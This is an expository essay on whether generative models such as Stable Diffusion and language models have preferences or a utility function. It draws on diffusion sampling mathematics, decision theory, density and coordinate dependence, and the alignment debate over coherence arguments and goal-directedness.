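# Whether generative models have preferences or a utility function

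## The question and the terms it needs

A generative model learns from a large collection of examples (photographs, sentences, recorded movements) to produce new samples that follow the same distribution. Image generators and the language models behind chatbots are both generative models. A utility function, a concept from economics and decision theory, assigns a number to each possible outcome so that an agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, often reason about what an advanced system would aim at, and what it would sacrifice to get there, as if it had a utility function. How far this reasoning applies to a generative model depends on whether the model has a utility function, or at least preferences, in a sense that helps predict what it will do.

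A short version of this dispute appeared on an online forum in December 2022, when Charlie Steiner (2022) argued in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of brief, roughly daily posts, that alignment researchers should talk less about "the human's utility function". He reasoned that a human is a collection of atoms, and nothing in the atoms determines a utility function. Observers assign preferences to people because doing so makes a convenient model. There is more than one way to model a person, so Steiner saw no single correct function to find. The habit he objected to is well established in the field. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), several standard methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (tuning a model on people's judgments of its outputs), assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

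In the comments, someone moved the question from humans to machines and claimed that Stable Diffusion, an image generator released that year, has a utility function. Another reader asked whether the claim was about the trained model responding to a prompt or the learning process working through a dataset, and what the outcomes and available actions were. The commenter answered that the outcomes are images, the actions are the steps that remove noise, and the utility function is the probability density over images, whose derivative the model learns. The reply was that the model learns the derivative of the *logarithm* of the density, and that it is unclear how to get from there to a utility function, because nobody makes images by searching for the point where the density is highest. At best, such a search would return the one image at the peak, and it might instead end at an abnormal input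 that fools the network. The commenter agreed and withdrew the claim.

Two other remarks in the thread did not depend on it. One participant allowed that plenty of things have a utility function in the colloquial sense that it is useful to model them as having consistent preferences, but doubted that this would help anyone think about the alignment of Stable Diffusion. Someone also suggested that the claim was really about guidance, an extra term during sampling that pushes the image toward a prompt. The commenter replied that it was about the basic model underneath.

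### How the models draw a sample

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image is left. (It works on a compressed encoding of the image, which another network turns into pixels at the end. The mathematics is the same.)

Training goes in the opposite direction, shrinking a training image's values very slightly, adding a little Gaussian noise, and repeating until almost nothing of the image remains. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) treated this as a continuous process running from time 0 to time $T$. The noising follows a fixed rule and isn't learned. At each time $t$ the noised images have a probability density $p_t$, which begins as the distribution of the data and ends as a Gaussian.

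Reversing this looks impossible at first, since adding noise appears to destroy information, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out. But a theorem of Anderson's from 1982 shows that the reversed process is also a diffusion, and that only one thing in it is unknown. That unknown is the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the sample. For an image, the score is a list of numbers, one per value in the image, giving the direction of small change that raises the log-density fastest. For a one-dimensional bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ it is just $-(x-m)/s^2$: it points back toward the mean, more strongly the further away $x$ lies. Song and colleagues write the reverse process as

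$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}.$$

Over a tiny step, the image changes by a predictable part, called the drift, plus some fresh noise. The term $f$ is the drift of the original noising (the slight shrinking), which the reverse step undoes. The score term pushes the image toward higher log-density at the current noise level, despite its minus sign, because time runs backward and $dt$ is negative. The function $g$ is the strength of the noise that the forward process was adding at time $t$, and the last term adds random noise of the same strength. A computer starts with pure noise, then repeatedly evaluates the network, makes the small move and adds new Gaussian noise. Early samplers typically repeated these steps about 1,000 times per image, according to Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

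Nobody can compute the score directly, since that would require a formula for the density of, say, all photographs. Training instead uses denoising score matching. The training program picks an image, a random time and some noise, and gives the network the noised image and the time. The target is the score of the noised image *given that one original*. For Gaussian noise, this is the vector from the noised image to the (slightly shrunk) original, divided by the variance of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the network's output and this target. Many originals could have led to the same noised image, so no network can match every target, and the output that minimizes the loss is their average. Lai and colleagues show that this average is exactly the score of $p_t$. The network therefore learns local gradients of the log-density without anyone evaluating the density itself,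 which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats as crucial for data with very many dimensions.

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, uses a simpler related method, Langevin dynamics, to explain why a diffusion sampler adds noise while trying to remove it. Langevin dynamics samples from a single fixed density by combining a drift up the log-density with random jitter. The drift pulls each sample toward higher density, as in optimisation, and the jitter is tuned to keep the population of samples exactly as spread out as the density requires. If a density has two well-separated peaks with half of the probability near each, an optimiser can correctly return either peak, but a sampler has to land near each one half the time.

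For diffusion models, where the density changes from step to step, Lai and colleagues describe a deterministic alternative that drops the added noise and halves the push along the score, so the only randomness is in the starting point. In the ideal case, its samples have the same distribution at every noise level as those from the noisy version.

Language models sample differently, generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing each one by a setting called the temperature, exponentiating the result and dividing by the total: $p_i = e^{z_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends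 it to the text and runs the network again. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, though taking the top token at every step need not produce the most probable text as a whole.

### Preferences and utility functions

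In ordinary philosophical use, a preference is more than a tendency to do one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which concern matters of value and belong to an agent. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a thinner reading, on which preferences are whatever choices reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers reject this reading and take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. But the thinner reading has the advantage that one can apply it to an image generator without first settling whether the generator judges anything. On this reading, a preference is a ranking of one option above another that shows in what a system chooses or brings about.

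A utility function demands a good deal more than a few such rankings. Write $A \preceq B$ for "B is at least as preferable as A". Two conditions concern the ranking itself:

- Completeness: for any two options, $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$ (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign the options numbers that reproduce their order. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and then C over A violates transitivity, and no assignment of numbers fits those picks as strict preferences. Someone could also exploit such an agent by charging it a small fee for each trade around the circle.

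Numbers that only reproduce an order are no use for weighing risks, however, because they carry no information about how much better one option is than another. For that, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned in 1944 to lotteries, options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. They added two conditions:

- Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, there is some probability $p$ at which a lottery giving A with probability $p$ and C otherwise is exactly as good as B for sure.
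- Independence: if $A \preceq B$, then mixing each of them with the same third option C, in the same proportions, leaves the order as it was.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility, $\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$. The set of lotteries must include every probabilistic mixture of any two lotteries in it.

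The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory illustrates the measurement with three holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same preferences. The utility function is unique only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so Bangkok has no absolute utility, and without further assumptions we can't say whether one person values it more than another does.

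People do not reliably meet the conditions. In an example due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so this combination of choices violates independence, and no utility function over these prizes yields both.

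The theorem also makes the questions put to the commenter in 2022 look less pedantic, because its four conditions can be applied only once someone has said what the outcomes are and which options are open. Under the theorem, preferences that meet those conditions *can be represented* as maximising expected utility, whatever process produces them, so it does not identify a mechanism in the agent.

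### Utility, reward, loss and probability

Four different quantities can be taken for a model's goal, and one system is enough to distinguish them. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) deals in part with diffusion models that generate routes through a maze. Planners of this type denoise a whole sequence of future states and actions at once, and the agent carries out the first action.

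The probability of a route is how often the model would generate it. A reward is a score that designers attach to states and actions, for example for reaching a goal square, and the total along a route measures how good the route is by the designers' standard. The training loss is the squared error described on the previous pages for score matching, applied to routes. Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights, and the finished model can plan without computing it. A utility function is any function that represents the planner's choices among options, provided those choices satisfy the axioms.

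The probability a model assigns to an output can be completely unrelated to the reward that output earns. Nuti and colleagues trained one model on exploratory routes with no particular destination. Such a model can reach a very low loss and still give most of its probability to routes that earn little reward, because its data contain aimless routes. Decision theory also separates probability from utility. On the standard interpretation, an agent's probabilities represent its beliefs, its utilities represent its desires, and its choices depend on both. Probabilities also have a fixed scale, since they must sum to one, whereas the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

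Part of the confusion arises because reward can be converted into probability under the right assumptions. Nuti and colleagues use a framework in which a route's reward determines the probability that it counts as optimal. Planning for reward then means sampling routes on the condition that they are optimal, so a model of probabilities can be used to plan.

### Where a utility function might be

The most basic candidate, used in the 2022 claim, is the log-density that a model learns from its data. The objection to it was that a sampler does not search for its maximum. Guidance involves a different kind of candidate. At each step, it adds to the score the gradient of another function, such as a classifier's confidence that the image shows a dog. The user can change that function or switch it off without changing the network.

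In reward training, developers start with a base model, which has learned only from data, and adjust its weights so that its outputs earn more reward. The tuned model might then retain something like a ranking of outputs after the reward function is no longer used.

A different proposal is that a prediction serves as a goal if a system predicts a course of events in which it succeeds and then takes the actions included in that prediction. This would be true even though the system has no separate component that scores outcomes.

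Researchers can also ask a language model directly: they offer it pairs of outcomes, record which it picks, and fit utilities to the answers. This comes closest to the procedure von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind, because the experimenter supplies both the outcomes and the options. The method leaves open whether the answers have any connection to what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

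## Is a model's log-probability its utility function?

The commenter's claim about Stable Diffusion rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A diffusion model learns the gradient of the log-density.
2. Sampling follows that gradient.
3. Whatever follows the gradient of a function is pursuing that function.

If all three premises hold, the model pursues the log-density, and it seems reasonable to call that its utility function. The first premise is nearly true. The second leaves out part of what a sampler does, and that part makes the third false. The conclusion also has a separate problem, because an image's density depends on the coordinates used to represent it, and a utility isn't supposed to.

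### What the network learns

A trained network only approximates the score, and the usual design of these networks doesn't guarantee that its output is the gradient of any function. Mathematicians call a field of arrows conservative if it is the gradient of a function. If a field isn't conservative, adding up the pushes along two routes between the same two images can give different totals, so the arrows don't determine how much higher one image ranks than the other.

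The field an ordinary score network learns need not be the gradient of any log-density, but in practice this seems to matter little. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, built a network that computes a log-density and took its gradient, which makes the field conservative by construction. It removed noise about as well as an ordinary score network, and slightly better at all but the lowest noise levels. Two such networks trained on separate sets of images gave almost the same log-density to each image, so a network can learn the log-density reliably.

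However, a model can learn the slopes of the log-density accurately and still get its heights wrong. Guth and colleagues show this with a mixture of two 1,000-dimensional Gaussians that have the same centre but different spreads. The samples lie close to two spheres, with almost nothing in between. A network trained at only one noise level can learn the slopes near each sphere and still misjudge the difference in log-density between the spheres, because no data constrain the slopes along the path between them. Ordinary diffusion models contain the missing information only implicitly, in the slopes they learn at noise levels high enough for the two groups to merge.

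*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) points out a further mismatch. With the standard noising process, the learned score can't exactly equal the gradient of the log-density of the images that the noisy sampler generates, unless that density is Gaussian at every noise level. This is because noising never makes the distribution of photographs exactly Gaussian in finite time, whereas the sampler starts from an exact Gaussian. These mismatches are all approximation errors, and I think they are weak objections to the 2022 claim, since a defender can say that the model has approximately the utility function in question.

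### Following a gradient without climbing

Premise 3 is attractive because hill climbing is the most familiar process that follows a gradient. A sampler also follows the gradient, and in one dimension we can calculate exactly where it ends up.

Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forward process adds noise until the variance is 100. A sampler starts with a random point from this noised curve, which has a standard deviation of 10. The deterministic sampler that Lai and colleagues describe adds no fresh noise and uses half the score. Solving its equation shows that the point's distance from the centre shrinks in proportion to the *standard deviation* of the noised data, so by a factor of 10. The finished samples have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the data. If the sampler used the full score, still without fresh noise, the distance would shrink in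 proportion to the *variance*, by a factor of 100, and the finished samples would crowd around the peak with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Both procedures follow the gradients of the same log-densities, in the same direction at every point, but one reproduces the data while the other moves toward higher density, where its samples crowd together. The ordinary noisy sampler uses the full score and adds just enough noise to undo this crowding, so it also reproduces the data. Knowing which gradient a process follows is therefore not enough to determine its outcome, and premise 3 is false as a general rule.

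The function whose gradient the sampler follows also changes during sampling. Suppose the data has two narrow peaks, at −3 and +3. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the noised density has a single peak at 0, and the score at x = 2 points toward 0. Near the end of sampling, the score at x = 2 points toward 3. If the log-density is a utility function, the model has a different one at every noise level, and the early ones move samples toward 0, where the final one has a very low value.

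### A typical sample and the mode

In one dimension, samples from a bell curve at least tend to fall near its peak. With many dimensions they don't. Suppose each of 10,000 numbers is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the kind of noise from which a diffusion sampler starts, and the size is realistic, since a color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. The log-density of a list $x$ of $D$ such numbers is

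$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the distance of $x$ from the centre. The mode, the point where the density is highest, is the list of 10,000 zeros. But each squared number averages 1, so the squared distance averages 10,000 and the distance is about 100. Nearly all samples lie between 98 and 102. Their log-density is about 5,000 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below that of the mode, which makes the mode about $10^{2171}$ times as dense as a typical sample.

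No one will ever see a sampler return the list of zeros, even though it has the highest density. The chance that a sample falls even within a distance of 50 from the centre is less than one in $10^{1380}$. This is because, in 10,000 dimensions, the region near the centre has so much less volume than the shell at distance 100 that its higher density can't make up for the difference. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video-generation models, uses the same example to distinguish density from typicality, which concerns where most of the probability lies. An agent with this log-density as its utility function would pick the zeros every time if it could choose any list.

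Samples from a Gaussian of this size all have nearly the same log-density, but Guth and colleagues found no such concentration in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Log-densities there cover a broad range, with sparse images at the top and heavily textured ones at the bottom. An image's density is very tightly and inversely related to the volume of images like it, so there are far more low-density images. A faithful sampler returns both kinds, so it still isn't maximising density. However, we can't infer from the Gaussian what the densest images are, so we have to examine them directly.

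### What the densest images look like

Karczewski and colleagues derived an equation for a path that leads to the single densest image compatible with a given noisy one. Following it exactly is impractical, since they estimate that each step for a 256 by 256 pixel image would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as running the network once. Their practical method is the climbing procedure from the one-dimensional example. It runs an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then stops adding noise but keeps the full push along the score. This finds the densest image almost exactly for Gaussian data, but for real data it is an approximation and isn't guaranteed to reach the highest peak.

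The method produced images with much higher log-density than ordinary samples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the paper compared the method's images at several noise levels with 512 ordinary samples each, and no ordinary sample was denser. On a model trained on FFHQ-256, a set of portrait photographs, the average log-density rose by about 5 bits for each of the 196,608 values in an image.

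The images were bad. They tended to be blank when the noise stopped early, at a high noise level. They looked like cartoon drawings when it stopped at a moderate level, and like blurry photographs when it stopped at a low one. None of the training sets contained cartoons. The same happened with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version of the generator in the 2022 claim, even though every prompt began with "A photo of".

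Two further tests help to explain this. Blurring real test portraits always raised their density, and more blur raised it more. The experimenters also compared density with the size of the image as a compressed PNG file, a rough measure of how much information the image contains. Over 1,344 images (192 at each of seven blur strengths, including none), they report a 97% correlation between the model's log-density and the amount of information, with higher density for images that contain less information. Blurring widens the range of both quantities, so I expect a weaker correlation among sharp photographs alone. The direction still makes sense, because a patch of hair can take a vast number of forms and the model has to divide its probability among them, while a smooth patch has few alternatives.

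A follow-up by the same researchers supports both the pattern and the caution about its strength. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, report a correlation of up to 84% between low density and PNG size for a model that generates 512 by 512 pixel images, with no blurring involved. Within the normal range of densities, denser images are smoother and less dense ones are more detailed. Quality suffers outside that range, where images far above it lose detail and images far below it break. They also built a sampler that lets the user set roughly how dense the result should be, without retraining the network. This control is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network already has an aim regarding density.

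The preference for simplicity, if one wants to call it that, doesn't even reflect the training data. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network. In almost all of them, simple images came first and busy ones last. For three of the model types, they then retrained using only the least dense 10% of the training images, which are the busiest. The new models ranked the test images much as before, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 1.00. Two of the three types largely kept the ranking after training on a single busy image. (The third, PixelCNN++, did not, and a network called DINOv2 was an exception on CIFAR-10 throughout, possibly because the experiment had to enlarge the images so much for it.)

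I think this is the hardest result to reconcile with the log-density argument. With less noise, the outputs are blank, blurred or cartoonish. A defender who says that a sampler is a *noisy* maximiser, as people are, would have to accept that these images show its true aim. But neither the training data nor the training objective favoured such images, and the model doesn't produce them in ordinary use. Assuming that Stable Diffusion seeks high density would lead to wrong predictions about practically every picture it makes.

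### Density depends on the coordinates

Set aside what samplers do and ask only whether the log-density could serve as a ranking of outcomes. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone measures volume differently. Under an invertible change of coordinates $z = f(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1},$$

where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches space near $x$. Stretching spreads the samples out and lowers the density, and squeezing raises it.

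If the logarithm of a positive quantity $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density over $\log x$ is highest at $\log x = 0$, where $x = 1$. The density over $x$ itself is that normal density divided by $x$, and it peaks at $x = e^{-1}$, about 0.37, where it is 0.66, compared with 0.40 at $x = 1$. An agent with the log-density as its utility would have to aim for 1 or for 0.37 depending on whether the density was over $\log x$ or $x$, even though the process that generates $x$ and its samples are the same in both cases.

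*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) criticises the use of low density to flag unusual inputs. It assumes a flawless density model to rule out estimation error as the cause of the problem. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, for any continuous score that stays above some fixed positive number, there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates that makes every point's density equal its score. A change of coordinates can therefore reverse the original density ranking or give every point the same density.

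Rescaling a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function never changes how it ranks outcomes. Changing coordinates, however, can reverse a ranking by log-density, because it adds a different amount to the log-density of each outcome.

Ordinary changes of coordinates have this effect too. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, on which the physical amount of light is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Converting a 256-by-256 portrait from stored values to amounts of light loses no information. But by the formula above, it raises the log-density of an image with every value at 10% of the maximum, relative to one with every value at 90%, by about half a million nats. That is close to the gap that Karczewski and colleagues produced between ordinary portraits and their densest ones. Stable Diffusion has a further complication, because its density applies to compressed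 encodings of images and not to the images that the commenter had in mind as outcomes.

StyleGAN, a portrait generator introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), turns random noise into an intermediate vector, called the style, and turns the style into a face. As the styles move toward their average, all faces converge on one "mean" face, which looks clean and is similar for every trained network. The centre of the style coordinates therefore produces an ordinary-looking face, whereas the search for high density in pixel coordinates, on portraits from the same collection, gave blurs and cartoons. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different kinds of model and the average style may not be the exact point of highest density.

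The pleasant result at the centre also depends on the data. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) attributes it to the portraits all showing a centred, aligned face. With paintings, moving toward the overall average gradually loses the subject the user asked for, so the paper computes a separate centre for each subject, such as flower paintings. In diffusion models, images lose detail as the starting noise shrinks toward zero. Karczewski and colleagues found that this shrinking raises the density of the finished image for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all of those they tried in the larger model.

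In models built from invertible steps, we can separate the contribution of stretching from the rest of the density. Glow, an image generator of this type, computes an image's log-density as the log-density of a noise vector plus a term for the stretching between noise and image. Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of CIFAR-10 images by total log-density had a correlation of 0.9975 with their ranking by the stretching term, but only 0.59 with their ranking by the density of the noise vector.

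#### Choosing a reference

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) offers a reasonable answer, arguing that modes stay where they are as long as we transform the measure of volume along with the coordinates. In the example above, we could decide that equal steps in $\log x$ count as equal amounts of volume. The mode is then 1 in any coordinates. But we have to choose this measure, and we can't tell from the samples which choice is right. Le Lan and Dinh make a related point about ratios. When we divide one density by another over the same outcomes, the stretching factor cancels, so the ratio is the same in any coordinates, but we have to choose the second density.

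A log-density can serve as a utility once a reference is fixed. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus random noise. The chance that option $x$ is chosen over option $x'$ depends on $\log p(x) - \log p(x')$. In the best-known version, that chance is $p(x)/(p(x)+p(x'))$, so an option three times as dense as the other is chosen three times out of four. The reference is the density from which the experimenter draws the options, and the paper verifies that the model keeps its form when the coordinates change. The log-density is a utility here because a chooser picks between pairs of options, which an image generator doesn't do when it draws a sample.

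Language models partly avoid the coordinate problem because they assign probabilities to separate pieces of text, and these probabilities don't depend on a unit of volume. But they still depend on what counts as one outcome. A model may divide the probability of a single answer among dozens of phrasings, and Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens, or even of language, can change the values in a similar way. The mode can also still differ from a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but it is still so improbable that in practice it will never occur.

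### Adding entropy to the utility

The best reply on behalf of the log-density gives up the claim that sampling maximises it and adds a second term. Suppose an agent chooses a whole distribution $q$ over outcomes, and values unpredictability as well as utility. Entropy, $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$, measures unpredictability: it is zero if one outcome is certain, and for a finite set of outcomes it is highest if all are equally likely. The agent's objective is then

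$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[u(x)] + H(q).$$

Now let the utility be $u(x) = \log p(x)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution. The two terms combine into

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of $p(x)/q(x)$ under $q$ is at most 1, whose logarithm is 0. So $J$ is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Sampling from the model's distribution is therefore the unique best policy for an agent that maximises expected log-probability plus entropy.

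The three tokens from the previous section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, show the trade-off:

| Way of choosing a token | Expected log-probability | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top token | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Each token a third of the time | −1.41 | 1.10 | −0.31 |
| The model's own probabilities | −0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

This reply explains why a sampler rarely produces the mode. It also avoids the problem with coordinates, because the stretching factor appears in both $p$ and $q$ and cancels.

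The derivation assumes only that $p$ is a probability distribution, so it also works for a loaded die, whose rolls maximise expected utility plus entropy if the utility of each face is the logarithm of its probability. It works for the random noise that a sampler starts from, and for Stable Diffusion before any training, when it could produce only noise. No set of outputs could be evidence against the claim that a model maximises this utility. This is a special case of the fact that anything maximises *some* utility, and if we already know a model's distribution, learning that it fits the formula doesn't help us predict what it will do. Even the weight on entropy is arbitrary, because doubling both it and the utility leaves the best policy unchanged.

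An agent with this objective isn't an expected utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, either. If two images have the same utility, the agent is indifferent between getting the first for certain and getting the second for certain. The independence condition requires it to stay indifferent when each option is mixed half and half with the first image. But the first option is still the first image for certain, while the second is now a coin flip between the two images, which scores higher under the objective because of its entropy. This agent often strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its possible results, which an agent that meets all four conditions never does.

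The formula is informative when $u$ is specified independently of $p$. If a designer writes down a reward $u$ before drawing any samples, the best policy is to sample each output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{u(x)}$. This predicts how the outputs should shift when the reward changes, and an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong.

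## When attributing a utility function says something

The formula that adds entropy to log-probability fits a loaded die as well as it fits Stable Diffusion. More generally, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a system has one rules out no behaviour. The claim needs a further condition before it can help predict what the system will do.

### The triviality argument

This point came up in a dispute in alignment research about advanced AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the view that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The view rests on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices violate conditions such as transitivity does worse by its own standards, like the agent that pays to trade around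 a circle. Rohin Shah replied to this view in an essay called "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior". As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning, any behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The claim that any behaviour maximises something has a short proof. Describe a system by a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of what it has observed and done. Let each step be worth 1 if the system takes the action its rule prescribes and 0 if it takes any other. The system then earns the most it possibly can at every step. (If some actions end the process early, a different rule might earn more by lasting longer. To prevent this, let every step after the first departure from the rule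 be worth 0 as well.)

If a robot's motors take their commands from a random number generator, some utility function still assigns its highest value to exactly what the robot does, even if it breaks down. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the point more generally: any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. But nobody can write this function down without already knowing what the robot did, so nobody can use it to predict what the robot will do next.

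Shah's argument doesn't rule out that advanced AI will pursue goals for some other reason. Grace defends the link between coherence and goals, and training could plausibly create one. If a training process scores a system on the outcomes it reaches, it will tend to remove behaviour that only leads back to where the system started. This may well be right, but the argument rests on how developers train systems, not on the representation theorem.

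### Holding the outcomes fixed

A commenter on Steiner's post gave a different reply to the triviality argument. A utility function covers choices in many situations, including ones that never arise. Because these situations share options, a choice in one limits which choices in the others are consistent with the same function.

Suppose a system chooses between pictures of a cat, a dog and a horse, two at a time. There are three pairs and two possible choices from each, so there are eight patterns of choice. Six of them match the six ways to rank the pictures. The other two are cycles, such as cat over dog, dog over horse and horse over cat, which violate transitivity, so no utility function fits them. If we see the system choose the cat over the dog and the dog over the horse, and we attribute a utility function to it, we predict that it will choose the cat over the horse, and that prediction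 can be wrong.

Adding options tightens the constraint quickly. Ten pictures make 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of those patterns, one for each possible ranking of the pictures, fit a utility function without ties. That is roughly one pattern in ten million.

If the system does choose in a circle, a defender of the utility function can say that we described the outcomes too coarsely, and that "a cat when the alternative was a dog" is a different outcome from "a cat when the alternative was a horse". This gives six outcomes, each in only one pair. A utility function can then fit any of the eight patterns of choices by assigning 1 to the chosen outcome in each pair and 0 to the rejected one. But the first two choices no longer predict the third.

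Sometimes outcomes should be described in more detail. A guest who prefers large slices of cake may take a small one when only one large slice is left, because taking the last large one would be rude. But the description has to be chosen before anyone looks at the choices it is meant to explain. Otherwise, someone defending the utility function can explain away any failed prediction by dividing an outcome into two.

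*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid the trivial result. It mentions two ways to do this, which are to leave the system's own actions out of the utility function or to penalise complicated functions. Most of the criteria below use a version of one of these.

### Prediction and compression

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as if it were a rational agent that chose its actions in light of its beliefs and desires. In what he called the physical stance, we predict behaviour from physics instead. For example, Newton's laws predict the parabola that a falling stone follows. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't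 explain why it takes that path rather than another, so Dennett's criterion correctly rules out attributing desires to it.

The intentional stance works badly when the observer knows too much. Someone who could calculate a person's every movement from physics would predict no better by attributing desires to that person, so by this standard whether the person has desires would depend on who is observing. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) accept this dependence and turn the stance into a calculation that an artificial observer can carry out.

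Their method compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description lists which output follows which input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available action toward it. Each kind gives the observed actions some probability. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

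where $M_g$ is the probability of the actions under the agent descriptions and $M_d$ their probability under the device descriptions. In an idealised version, a device description that takes $\ell$ bits to write down starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and a similar weighting can apply to goals. A longer description then has to make up for its length by predicting better, which is why researchers call this a compression criterion.

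The experimenters chose the paths of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and to its last move, which still allows about $3 \times 10^{14}$ fixed rules. An agent had one of four goals, one for each balloon. The numbers below are negative log-probabilities, so lower is better, and a gap of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

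| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The wall-follower is a good result for the method. A rule to turn when there is a wall in front predicts the triangle's path much better than any of the four goals, even though the triangle can look as if it wants to avoid walls. The slow route to a balloon is also encouraging, because it shows that a system can count as an agent without being very good at reaching its goal.

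The path between two balloons is harder to classify. It looks like the work of an agent if goals can change and of a device if they can't. Orseau and colleagues apply a small penalty for each change. Without it, almost any path could be described as the work of an agent with a new goal at every step, and the triviality argument would return. The random path shows a different weakness, which is that one description can beat the other even when both are useless. The method gives this path a 92% probability of being a device, yet neither description does better than guessing that all four moves are equally likely, which would score 138.6.

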